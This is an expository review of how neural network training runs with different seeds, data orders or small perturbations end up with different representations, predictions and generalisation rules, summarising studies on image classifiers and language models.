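Ainsworth and colleagues built an example by hand. Two tiny networks have to decide whether a point in a square lies in the upper left quarter, which requires x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. One network checks x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse. Working through the layers shows that both compute

$$-\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - \mathrm{relu}(-x_2)$$

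everywhere in the square, so they agree on the score as well as the answer. With two neurons in each of two layers, there are only four possible reorderings, and none gives a path without a barrier. If the neurons stay in their original order, the first-layer weights cancel out halfway along the line, and the blended network ignores its input altogether.

No training run produced these networks. Ainsworth and colleagues infer from the example that SGD favours solutions that can be connected, since the loss surface also contains others.

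Trained networks can also differ in this way. The best-known case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, examined small networks that had learned it perfectly. The networks placed the numbers around circles, so that two inputs became two angles, α and β. Some then found the angle of the sum by multiplication:

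$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Others averaged the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\Big)\cdot\Big(\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoint of the two inputs lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the line's direction depends only on their sum. The midpoint gets closer to the centre as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle, and at the centre the direction is impossible to read, so these networks had to combine several circles. Accuracy alone would not have revealed which method a network used. Small changes to the settings or the initial weights could decide which method it learned, and some networks used both.

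### Matching behaviour after opposite histories

Mutlu trained pairs of small image classifiers that came to match in behaviour but not in their activations. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then on 5 to 9 for ten more, while the other trained on the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order. Mutlu counted a pair as matching in behaviour once both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

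In the 16 pairs that met this criterion, the average difference in representation was 0.139, measured as 1 minus the average CKA of two layers. More shared training did not reduce the difference. In a separate set of five pairs, it was 0.153 after 10,000 shared steps and 0.190 after 50,000, though five pairs are too few to show that it was growing. The result was similar when the two early tasks contained all ten digits and differed only in whether the images were rotated.

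Reversing the order of two whole tasks is a much larger difference between runs than a rounding error or a new shuffle of the data, so the experiment doesn't show that tiny differences leave such traces. The score of 0.139 by itself also doesn't show that task order was the cause, because any two networks that have moved apart will have a CKA below 1. Pairs of networks trained with the same task order but a tiny initial disturbance would provide a useful baseline.

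Mutlu also froze the networks and trained a simple new classifier on one layer's activations. With 50 labelled examples per digit, the classifier was 0.58 percentage points more accurate on the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first. This difference is small, but its consistent direction makes it better evidence that task order has a lasting effect. With 500 examples per digit, the gap was 0.09 points, so the two kinds of network contained nearly the same usable information about the digits, arranged differently.

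If two networks behave the same on the inputs where someone has compared them, an engineer can use either one for those inputs, even if their mechanisms differ. The difference can matter on other inputs, where the two networks may give different answers. It also matters to researchers who study how one network works, because their explanation may not hold for another network trained the same way, even if its test score is identical.

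## Do runs that reach the same loss make the same predictions?

Runs of the same training recipe usually reach nearly the same accuracy on new data similar to the training data, but they often give different answers to individual inputs. When language models generate whole passages, a few changed predictions can make the texts entirely different. Average accuracy sometimes varies between runs too, especially when fine-tuning is unstable or the test data differ from the training data.

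### Lucky seeds do not stay lucky

For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. Networks trained for 64 epochs classified 94.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. The best runs scored above 95%, so they made over 10% fewer errors than average.

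To test whether it helps to train many times and keep the best network, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000. If some seeds produce better networks, the networks that do well on one half should also do well on the other.

After short training, networks that scored higher on the first half of the test images also tended to score higher on the second half. After 64 epochs, this relationship had almost disappeared. The network with the highest score on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the best quarter of runs on the first half beat the second-half average by only 0.02 points. Someone who picks a seed by its test score is therefore mostly picking a network that happened to do well on those particular images.

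### Separating real differences from luck

Jordan explains this luck by treating each test image as a biased coin. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of networks should get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

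If errors on all the images are independent, the variance of the test error between runs is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

where *n* is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of runs that get image *i* wrong. An image that every run gets right adds nothing, and neither does one that every run gets wrong. An image that half the runs get wrong adds the most.

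Now suppose that some networks really are better than others. They will tend to be right on many images at once, so the scores will spread out more than this formula predicts. Jordan proved that the excess gives an unbiased estimate of the distribution-wise variance, which is how much true accuracy varies between runs:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\Big(\text{observed variance}-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\Big)$$

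"Unbiased" means the estimate is right on average over all the test sets one might have drawn. The results in the table are standard deviations, in percentage points.

| Length of training | Observed spread | Spread if errors are independent | Estimated true spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 |

After four epochs, some networks were clearly better than others. After 64, the true spread was only about three images in 10,000.

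True accuracy probably varies little between runs once training has nearly converged, however many epochs that takes. Jordan (2024) draws this conclusion in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, which repeated the measurement with a much faster recipe, using 10,000 runs for each of six settings. The runs lasted about 20 epochs at most, and the estimated spread in true accuracy was between 0.018 and 0.037 points. The earlier recipe varied far more after a similar number of epochs.

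### Why equally good runs get different scores

The spread on a test set follows from a property called *class-wise calibration*. A training recipe has this property if 30% of the images that 30% of runs classify as a cat really are cats, and the same holds for every other class and percentage. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this is approximately true of several kinds of image classifier, but they did not prove why.

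With two classes, the consequence is easy to derive. Suppose that a share *q* of runs classify an image as positive. Calibration means that such images are positive with probability *q*. A randomly chosen run can be wrong in two ways:

- It answers "positive" and the image is negative, with probability q(1 − q).
- It answers "negative" and the image is positive, also with probability q(1 − q).

The expected error is therefore 2q(1 − q). The variance of a run's result on that image is q(1 − q), whichever answer is correct, so it is half the expected error. Averaging over *n* test images gives

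$$\text{variance of the test error}\approx\frac{\text{error}}{2n}$$

as long as the true spread is small enough to ignore. With an error of 5% and 10,000 test images, the variance is 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025. Its square root is a spread of about 0.16 percentage points. Two equally good networks would then differ by more than 0.3 points in nearly one comparison in five.

Jordan checked this formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The predicted and measured spreads matched closely, with an R² of 0.996. For tasks with *k* classes, Jordan proved only a lower limit on the variance, error/(nk). For ordinary CIFAR-10, this gives a spread of at least 0.07 points, about half the measured spread.

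A calibrated recipe will therefore always produce some variation in test scores. Engineers can reduce it by making the networks more accurate or the test set larger, but other methods may harm calibration. In the 2024 experiments, Jordan averaged each network's predictions over shifted and mirrored copies of each test image. In the basic setting, this reduced the spread in scores from 0.157 to 0.128 points but raised the calibration error from 0.031 to 0.053.

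### How many mistakes do two runs share?

Calibration also implies that two runs should disagree about as often as each is wrong. If a share *q* of runs classify an image as positive, two random runs disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q), which equals the expected error under calibration. Jiang and colleagues proved that this holds on average for any number of classes.

Suppose two networks each misclassify 500 of the same 10,000 images, which belong to two classes. According to this rule, the networks disagree on 500 images, so they share 250 mistakes and each makes another 250 that the other does not.

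Jiang and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of classifiers trained on the same data with different seeds. The error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement, even when the networks got more than half the images wrong. The CIFAR-10 classifiers of Summers and Dinneen also fit, with an error of about 10% and disagreement of 10.7%. The rule works less well for the ResNet-50 networks that Zhuang and colleagues trained on ImageNet, which were wrong on 23.4% of images but disagreed on only 14.9%.

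If the rule were reliable, engineers could estimate a model's accuracy without correct answers by training it twice and counting how often the two runs disagree. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, doubt that this is practical. They show that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of error would be most useful. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires the correct answers that the method was meant to do without.

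Fine-tuned language models can share many more of their mistakes. The table compares error and disagreement for RoBERTa-large models that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned with five seeds per task. They averaged disagreement over all ten pairs of models for each task.

| Task | Average error | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 15.0% | 5.2% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 4.3% | 1.9% |
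| QNLI (does a sentence contain the answer?) | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 31.6% | 20.9% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 21.0% | 23.8% |
| COPA (two-choice reasoning) | 26.8% | 32.4% |

On BoolQ, two runs shared more than four fifths of their mistakes. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights, which may have given them the same weaknesses. The starting weights can't be the whole explanation, because the runs on COPA also started from them and shared fewer than half of their mistakes. Agreement tended to be higher on tasks with more training data, but the correlation was only 0.41.

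*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* reports that higher-capacity medical models were more accurate and therefore gave more consistent predictions for individual patients.

### When average accuracy varies too

Jordan found two exceptions to the rule that true accuracy hardly varies. The first was fine-tuning BERT-Large, the larger of BERT's two standard sizes. Jordan fine-tuned each size 1,000 times on MRPC, a task in which the model classifies whether two sentences mean the same thing.

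| Model | Observed spread on the test set (points) | Estimated true spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

BERT-Base behaved much like the image classifiers. The 15% of seeds that did best on the validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data. With BERT-Large, nearly all the variation came from real differences between the models, and test accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs. Training several times and keeping the best model is therefore worthwhile for BERT-Large but nearly useless for BERT-Base. Earlier work cited by Jordan suggests that BERT-Large's instability can be avoided, for example by warming up the learning rate and training for longer with smaller steps.

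*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a more recent fine-tuning project, had a similar problem. Scores from runs that differed only in their seed varied by about twice the usual sampling error, which was 3.4 points either way on its benchmark of about 1,000 questions. Independent errors can't explain this, because they never make runs vary by more than the sampling error. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs, for instance, the spread between runs was 0.15 points, while the standard sampling error was 0.23. Much of the variation in the fine-tuning project must therefore reflect real differences between the models.

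Pretraining runs that reach a similar loss can also differ in benchmark accuracy. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Their loss on Wikipedia text was relatively stable, as was their accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation. Their accuracy on other benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the initial weights changed. Some of this variation could be chance, since scores on benchmarks with few questions are noisy.

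Training settings affect how much true accuracy varies. When Jordan doubled the learning rate of the CIFAR-10 recipe from its best value, the observed spread rose from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated true variance rose about fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that does not add much true variance. This fits the finding that higher learning rates make nearby runs separate faster, but the evidence comes from one recipe.

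Training setups that reach the same accuracy can differ in how much their runs vary. Jordan lowered accuracy to 87.5% either by removing 80% of the training images or by removing data augmentation. The runs without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance as the runs with fewer images.

The second exception was test data unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 classifiers on ImageNet and tested each on five sets of images.

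| Test images | Estimated true spread (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs chosen to match ImageNet) | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 0.257 |

The spread in accuracy between runs was more than seven times as large on sketches as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The best and worst of 50 runs can be expected to differ by more than one percentage point on sketches. Accuracy on sketches had almost no correlation with accuracy on ObjectNet, so a network that did well on one unfamiliar set was not generally more robust. The clearest correlation was between accuracy on sketches and accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like images, but it was weak (an R² of 0.14).

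One possible explanation comes from a simpler model that Cohen-Wang and colleagues analysed in 2024. If an unfamiliar input has features that never occurred in training, the network's response to them depends more on its random initial weights, because nothing in the training data changed that response. The differences in Jordan's experiment are still modest, and runs can differ far more when chance determines which rule they learn.

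### How language models agree and disagree during training

Van der Wal and colleagues used the ten PolyPythias runs at each model size to track agreement throughout pretraining. They compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of the seed-0 run. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models had barely started to learn the tasks, and had fallen to its final level of about 0.5 by step 10,000. They suggest that agreement was high early on because the models all began by choosing the same wrong default answers.

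Only two of the 50 runs, the outliers with 410 million weights, had a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Van der Wal and colleagues sorted each checkpoint into one of five states according to statistics of its weights. The other runs moved through the states in order, while the outliers fell back to earlier ones. The outliers left the normal sequence long before their accuracy dropped, which suggests that engineers might be able to detect a failing run early. But reliable predictions of final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, and two unusual runs are very little evidence for a general warning sign.

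Multiple-choice answers are a coarse measure of how a language model behaves. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that PolyPythias models gave to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two models *p* and *q* is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

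where the sum runs over all tokens *s*. It is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and that *p* gives them 50% each while *q* gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is then about 0.51 nats. In the other direction it is 0.37, because the formula weights each token by the first model's probability.

Fehlauer and colleagues used five seeds at each of the five sizes and a sample of 4,662 tokens. They found four phases:

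| Training steps | What the models learn | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Very little, and all tokens have nearly equal probability | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is, regardless of context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use context | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | Better use of context | Falls slowly, mainly in larger models |

The loss fell throughout all four phases, so in the third phase the models improved while becoming less alike. This is possible because there are many ways to improve. For example, two models might both give the correct token a probability of 1% at first. If one later gives it 60% and the other 20%, both have become much better, but their predictions now differ.

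In the last phase, larger models became similar again faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had been at the start. The largest had 410 million weights, so the results do not show how closely today's biggest models would agree.

The average also hides large differences between words. The models' predictions converged well for common words and for function words such as "the" and "of". Predictions for rare words ended further apart than they began, and those for nouns ended no closer. Before training, every model gives all words nearly equal probability, so they agree without having learned anything. Training then led them to different predictions for rare words. Since names and technical terms are often rare, two models whose predictions are similar on average might still differ in some of the facts they have learned.

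Fehlauer and colleagues note that the last phase begins when induction heads form, the parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will come next. They suggest that these heads may make training more stable. The learning rate schedule could also explain the timing, because the rate stops rising at around step 2,000 and then begins to fall. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the schedule may have affected their results. Separating the two explanations would require runs in which the learning rate peaks at a different time.

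### Same loss, different answers

Changing the seed alters a run from the beginning, but one tiny disturbance partway through training can also change many of the model's answers. Liu and colleagues measured this by comparing answers from the original and disturbed versions of their 77-million-weight language model.

At step 2,000, the weights were changed by one part in 100,000. After another 200 steps, the changed and unchanged models disagreed about the most likely next token in 35.7% of cases and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. When both wrote 64 tokens in reply to each of 128 prompts, always choosing the most likely token, they produced identical text for only one of the 128 prompts. The loss on new text was almost unchanged.

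The result was very different when they disturbed the same run at step 4,000. These are the figures after another 1,000 steps of training:

| | Disturbed at step 2,000 | Disturbed at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top predictions that differed | About 27% | 1% to 1.5% |
| Benchmark answers that differed | 13% | 1% |
| Generated texts that stayed identical | 0% | 75% |

The learning rate was about 87% of its maximum at step 2,000 and about 23% at step 4,000, which probably explains much of the contrast. Two other seeds also had sensitive and stable checkpoints, but at different steps. One of them was much less sensitive even at its worst checkpoint, so 35.7% is not typical for models of this kind.

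Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo-1B, which has about 1.5 billion weights. A disturbance changed only about 2.3% of top predictions after both 200 and 1,000 steps. About 64% of the generated texts were still identical after 1,000 steps.

This does not establish that larger models are more stable. The researchers trained the small model from scratch but only continued training a pretrained OLMo-1B, with a maximum learning rate 40 times lower. In a related test on the larger model, with a different optimiser for most of its weights, even switching the training data changed only 3% to 13% of top predictions after 200 steps. Under these settings, hardly any change could have had a large effect. A fair comparison would disturb both models at the same stage of pretraining from scratch.

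### Why the loss hides changed answers

A model's top prediction changes easily when two tokens are nearly tied. If it gives one token a probability of 31% and another 30%, a slight change to the weights might reverse these figures. If the first token is the correct one, the loss on that token then rises by about 0.03 nats. If the second is correct, the loss falls by the same amount. Over thousands of tokens these rises and falls mostly cancel, but each reversal still counts as a changed prediction.

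The model calculates a score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the highest score exceeds the second-highest by μ, the top prediction can't change unless some score changes by at least μ/2. A change large enough to flip a near-tie can therefore leave a confident prediction the same.

Benchmark accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change. On 200 questions from PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical knowledge, the disturbance at step 2,000 changed 28 answers but left accuracy unchanged at 56.0%. Fourteen answers must have gone from wrong to right and fourteen from right to wrong. Since 56% is not far above guessing, the small model probably scored the two choices almost equally on many of the questions. A stronger model would presumably have fewer near-ties.

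Differences between two versions of a model grow when they generate text. Once one version chooses a different token, the two are continuing different texts, so their next choices may differ even where they would have agreed on the same text. For OLMo-1B, 2.3% of single predictions changed, but 36% of 64-token generated texts did. If each token had an independent 2.3% chance of changing, about 77% of the texts would have changed. The actual share was lower, probably because near-ties between tokens are rarer when a model follows its own most likely choices than in text written by people.

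How much these differences matter depends on how the model is used. Two different passages may be equally good, and it is harmless for two versions to choose different synonyms that were almost equally likely. But a test of one version is weaker evidence about what another would write than you might expect from their nearly equal losses.

### Making training less sensitive

Liu and colleagues also tried to make training more stable at its most sensitive points. They first trained a model normally and calculated a sensitivity score every 500 steps, by estimating how strongly an Adam step would amplify a small difference. They then trained again and changed the optimiser during the four intervals with the highest scores. During those intervals, the method

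- lowered the learning rate,
- weakened the running average of past gradients,
- slowed changes to the running average of squared gradients,
- increased the number that divides each update, and
- limited the size of each update relative to the weights.

After the same disturbance at step 2,000, disagreement on the top prediction fell from 35.7% to 0.83%, and disagreement on benchmark questions fell from 16.2% to 0.07%. The share of identical texts rose from 0.8% to 88.3%.

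This stability made the model worse at predicting text. The table compares different strengths of the method. The middle column gives the gap between the two versions' updates after 200 steps, relative to the size of an update and averaged over ten checkpoints.

| Method | Gap between updates | Final loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.514 | 3.919 |
| Mild stabilisation | 0.453 | 3.934 |
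| Medium stabilisation | 0.227 | 4.030 |
| Strong stabilisation | 0.137 | 4.143 |
| Medium, timed by gradient size | 0.244 | 4.028 |

The medium version produced the large improvement in agreement, but its loss was 0.11 nats higher than with ordinary training, so it gave the correct token about 10% less probability on average. That is a considerable drop for a language model. The method also needs an earlier run to calculate the scores.

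The sensitivity score contributed little. When Liu and colleagues applied the same changes at the checkpoints with the largest gradients instead, top-prediction disagreement was slightly lower, at 0.76%, although fewer texts stayed identical. Across the ten checkpoints of the original run, the final gap between updates also correlated much more strongly with the learning rate (0.98) than with the score (0.64). Most of the benefit may therefore come from taking smaller steps during the part of training when steps would otherwise be large.

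Liu and colleagues tested the stabilised runs only by disturbing training once and keeping the later batches identical. Two stabilised runs with different seeds would still start from different weights and train on the data in a different order, so their predictions might differ about as often as those of ordinary runs.

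## When do equally successful runs behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs?

Equally accurate runs can behave very differently when more than one rule fits the training data and the training recipe doesn't strongly favour any of them. The rule a run learns may then depend on chance, and the difference may only appear on inputs where the rules give different answers. On those inputs, one run can get everything right and another everything wrong. Often, though, all runs of a recipe learn the same rule or fail in the same way.

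### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose that rule A and rule B give the same answer to every training example. Networks that follow either rule then have the same training loss, so which rule a network learns depends on other factors, such as which one it learns faster or which one needs smaller weights. If those factors favor one rule only weakly, a new seed or even a rounding error may determine which rule the network learns, much as in the one-weight model, where two runs on either side of a ridge ended in different valleys.

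D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training recipe *underspecified* if it can return many different networks that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which a network scores better on such data by learning the wrong rule. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions came to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Using the marks improves any run's accuracy on such data, so retraining with a new seed would not fix the problem. With an underspecified recipe, some runs may learn the intended rule, but ordinary tests can't show which ones.

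Suppose that 60% of runs learn rule A, which is the intended one, and 40% learn rule B. (The rules could concern anything, including which goal to pursue.) Someone then tests the runs on 1,000 inputs where the two rules conflict. The average accuracy is 60%, but every run scores either 100% or 0%. The standard deviation between runs is

$$\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.49$$

or 49 percentage points. If each run instead had an independent 60% chance of getting each input right, the average would be the same, but the standard deviation would be only √(0.24/1,000), or about 1.5 points. In both cases, about 60% of runs get any given input right. The two situations look different only if someone compares the scores of whole runs.

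An ordinary test could easily miss the split. If the rules conflict on 10 of 10,000 test inputs, the two kinds of run differ by 0.1 percentage points in accuracy, which is less than the spread Jordan found between almost equally good image classifiers.

Training a few more runs helps if both rules are common. Five runs then have a 91% chance of including at least one that learns each rule. But if only 5% of runs learn rule B, five runs have a 23% chance of including at least one that does, and it would take 59 runs to raise that to 95%.

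### Early evidence from language and images

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same pretrained weights and dataset, MNLI, and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. On new examples of the same kind, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

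McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This fails when the subject and object change places, since a doctor can visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor. On such pairs, the runs' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. The runs therefore seem to have relied on the shortcut to different degrees, unlike the all-or-nothing runs in the example above.

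McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many equally attractive minima, so chance determines which one a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same 100 models and found evidence for something like this. They measured the loss barriers between pairs of models on ordinary MNLI examples. The models fell into two clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and higher ones between the clusters.

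| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary examples | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on HANS pairs where shared words mislead | 30.1% | 9.6% |

Models in the smaller cluster seemed to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one had learned something about syntax. Learning syntax led to another shortcut, treating a sentence as if it implied every clause inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the artist slept, and models in the smaller cluster tended to do better on sentence pairs like this.

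Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to recognise duplicate questions and again found two clusters. As training continued, some models near the boundary moved towards the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further into it, so more training would not have brought all the runs together. Reordering does not seem to explain the clusters either. Weight matching within the attention heads found nothing to reorder, although other reorderings might exist.

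D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 50 seeds and tested the networks on damaged versions of the images and on the unusual scenes in ObjectNet.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
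| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

Runs differed about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. On ObjectNet, the runs had similar accuracy, but two runs gave different answers to 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet.

A much larger network, pretrained on 300 million images, had the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it 30 times. Its average accuracy on ImageNet was 86.2%, with a standard deviation across runs of 0.1 percentage points, but on images with altered contrast the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

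Researchers fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs. Two of them gave about equally reliable probabilities for photographs from the four types of camera in the training data. On a fifth type, which was not in the training data, one network's probabilities were clearly less reliable than the other's. A hospital with that camera could not have predicted this from the ordinary test results.

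### Which data make runs settle on a rule

The most detailed study of how data affect the choice between rules is by Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained small language models, with six layers and a vocabulary of 72 words, to turn statements into questions. The correct rule is *hierarchical*, meaning that it depends on the structure of the sentence. It moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler *linear* rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which here produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

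The hierarchical rule and the linear rule gave the same answer to every training question. Every run answered new questions of the same kind perfectly. On questions where the rules give different answers, a run that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

The other half of the training data consisted of statements that the model only had to copy. Some had a clause separating the subject from its verb (*centre embedding*), as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". To predict the verb, a model has to keep track of the subject, because nearby words are a poor guide. In *right-branching* statements, extra clauses come at the end, so nearby words are usually enough. Qin and colleagues varied the mix of the two types and trained models with 50 random seeds on each version.

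| Statements to copy | What the runs learned |
|---|---|
| All centre-embedded | Mostly the hierarchical rule |
| 1% right-branching | The hierarchical rule, but much less reliably |
| 10% right-branching | More unstable runs, with stable ones split between the two rules |
| 99% right-branching | The linear rule |
| All right-branching | Neither rule (accuracy of about 25%) |

The copying task thus influenced how models formed questions, even though copying a statement does not require either rule.

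To measure stability, Qin and colleagues tested each run on the conflicting questions every 2,000 steps and calculated the average change from one test to the next:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \big|\mathrm{Acc}_t - \mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}\big|$$

Here Acc is accuracy on the conflicting questions, *T* is the set of tests, and TV is total variation. Each run lasted 300,000 steps, long enough for about 150 tests. Total variation is about 0.7 points for a run that switches once from 0% to 100% and stays there, and 40 points for a run that keeps alternating between 30% and 70%.

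In all the mixtures, the stable runs finished with either 0% or 100% accuracy on conflicting questions. The unstable runs had not settled on a rule, and their accuracy on these questions kept swinging while their accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. The final score of an unstable run depends partly on when training stops, so some of the variation between finished runs comes from swings within individual runs.

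The timing of the comparison matters too. On the original version of the data, all the runs followed the linear rule when their training loss levelled off, and some moved towards the hierarchical rule only later. Someone who compared the seeds when the loss levelled off would have concluded that the recipe always produced the same rule.

Qin and colleagues also varied the number of sentence structures among the centre-embedded statements, while keeping the number of statements at 50,000. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models mostly memorised. They applied the hierarchical rule to sentences like those they had seen and answered almost at random on others. With at least 50 structures, runs reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Between about 5 and 20, training was unstable and results differed between seeds, probably because the data were too varied to memorise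 but not varied enough to teach a general rule.

These models learned an artificial language, and Qin and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to larger models or to training on many tasks at once.

### How gradual odds can look like a sudden jump

When runs either succeed or fail, their scores form two peaks with few results in between. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that this explains some of the sudden improvements researchers have seen as language models get larger. The following made-up example assumes that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 0%.

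| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average accuracy | Most common accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 22.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 45% | 40.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 65% | 58.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 85% | 76.5% | 90% |

The chance of success and the share of good models both rise by 20 percentage points with each step up in size, but the most common result jumps from 0% to 90% between sizes 3 and 4. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they might see a jump at any point, or see performance rise, fall and rise again.

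Zhao and colleagues studied small transformers that learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They trained 200 runs with different random seeds at each model size and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common accuracy jumped while the average rose more smoothly.

Successful runs first appeared when the models had three layers or, in the experiments that varied width, two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so a researcher who trained one model of each size would probably have overestimated it.

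In a similar counting task, accuracy jumped suddenly with size for one seed but rose almost in a straight line for another. These were the most extreme of the 250 seeds, so they show the range of possible trends rather than typical ones.

They found two peaks in larger models too. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then continued training it on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, using 80 seeds per mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to 0%. At 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing randomly among four options.

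A score near zero on a four-option test means that a model isn't giving valid answers. The split was therefore mainly between runs that had relearned the answer format and runs that had not, and is weaker evidence of differences in their knowledge. Retraining from a damaged model is also a substitute for repeating all of pretraining, which would have cost far too much.

Two peaks can be an artefact of scoring. If a 40-digit sum counts as wrong whenever a single digit is wrong, a small improvement in accuracy per digit can raise the score a lot. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with measures based on the loss, which change smoothly, and still found two peaks for MMLU, question formation and addition. The Qwen runs' loss on their training mixture had only one peak, so it did not reveal the split.

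### When the order of the data is enough

Data order alone may determine whether a network learns a general rule. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues fine-tuned image networks to decide whether two objects in a picture were identical. They trained each network on one of four kinds of object (squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes or photographs of real things) and tested it on all four.

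The best results came from a vision transformer with 86 million weights that had first learned to match images with captions. After fine-tuning on squiggles, its median accuracy over five seeds was between 96.7% and 99.1% on the three unfamiliar kinds of object. But one of the five seeds did much worse on all three. The second-best network, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on handwritten characters, had two such seeds out of five.

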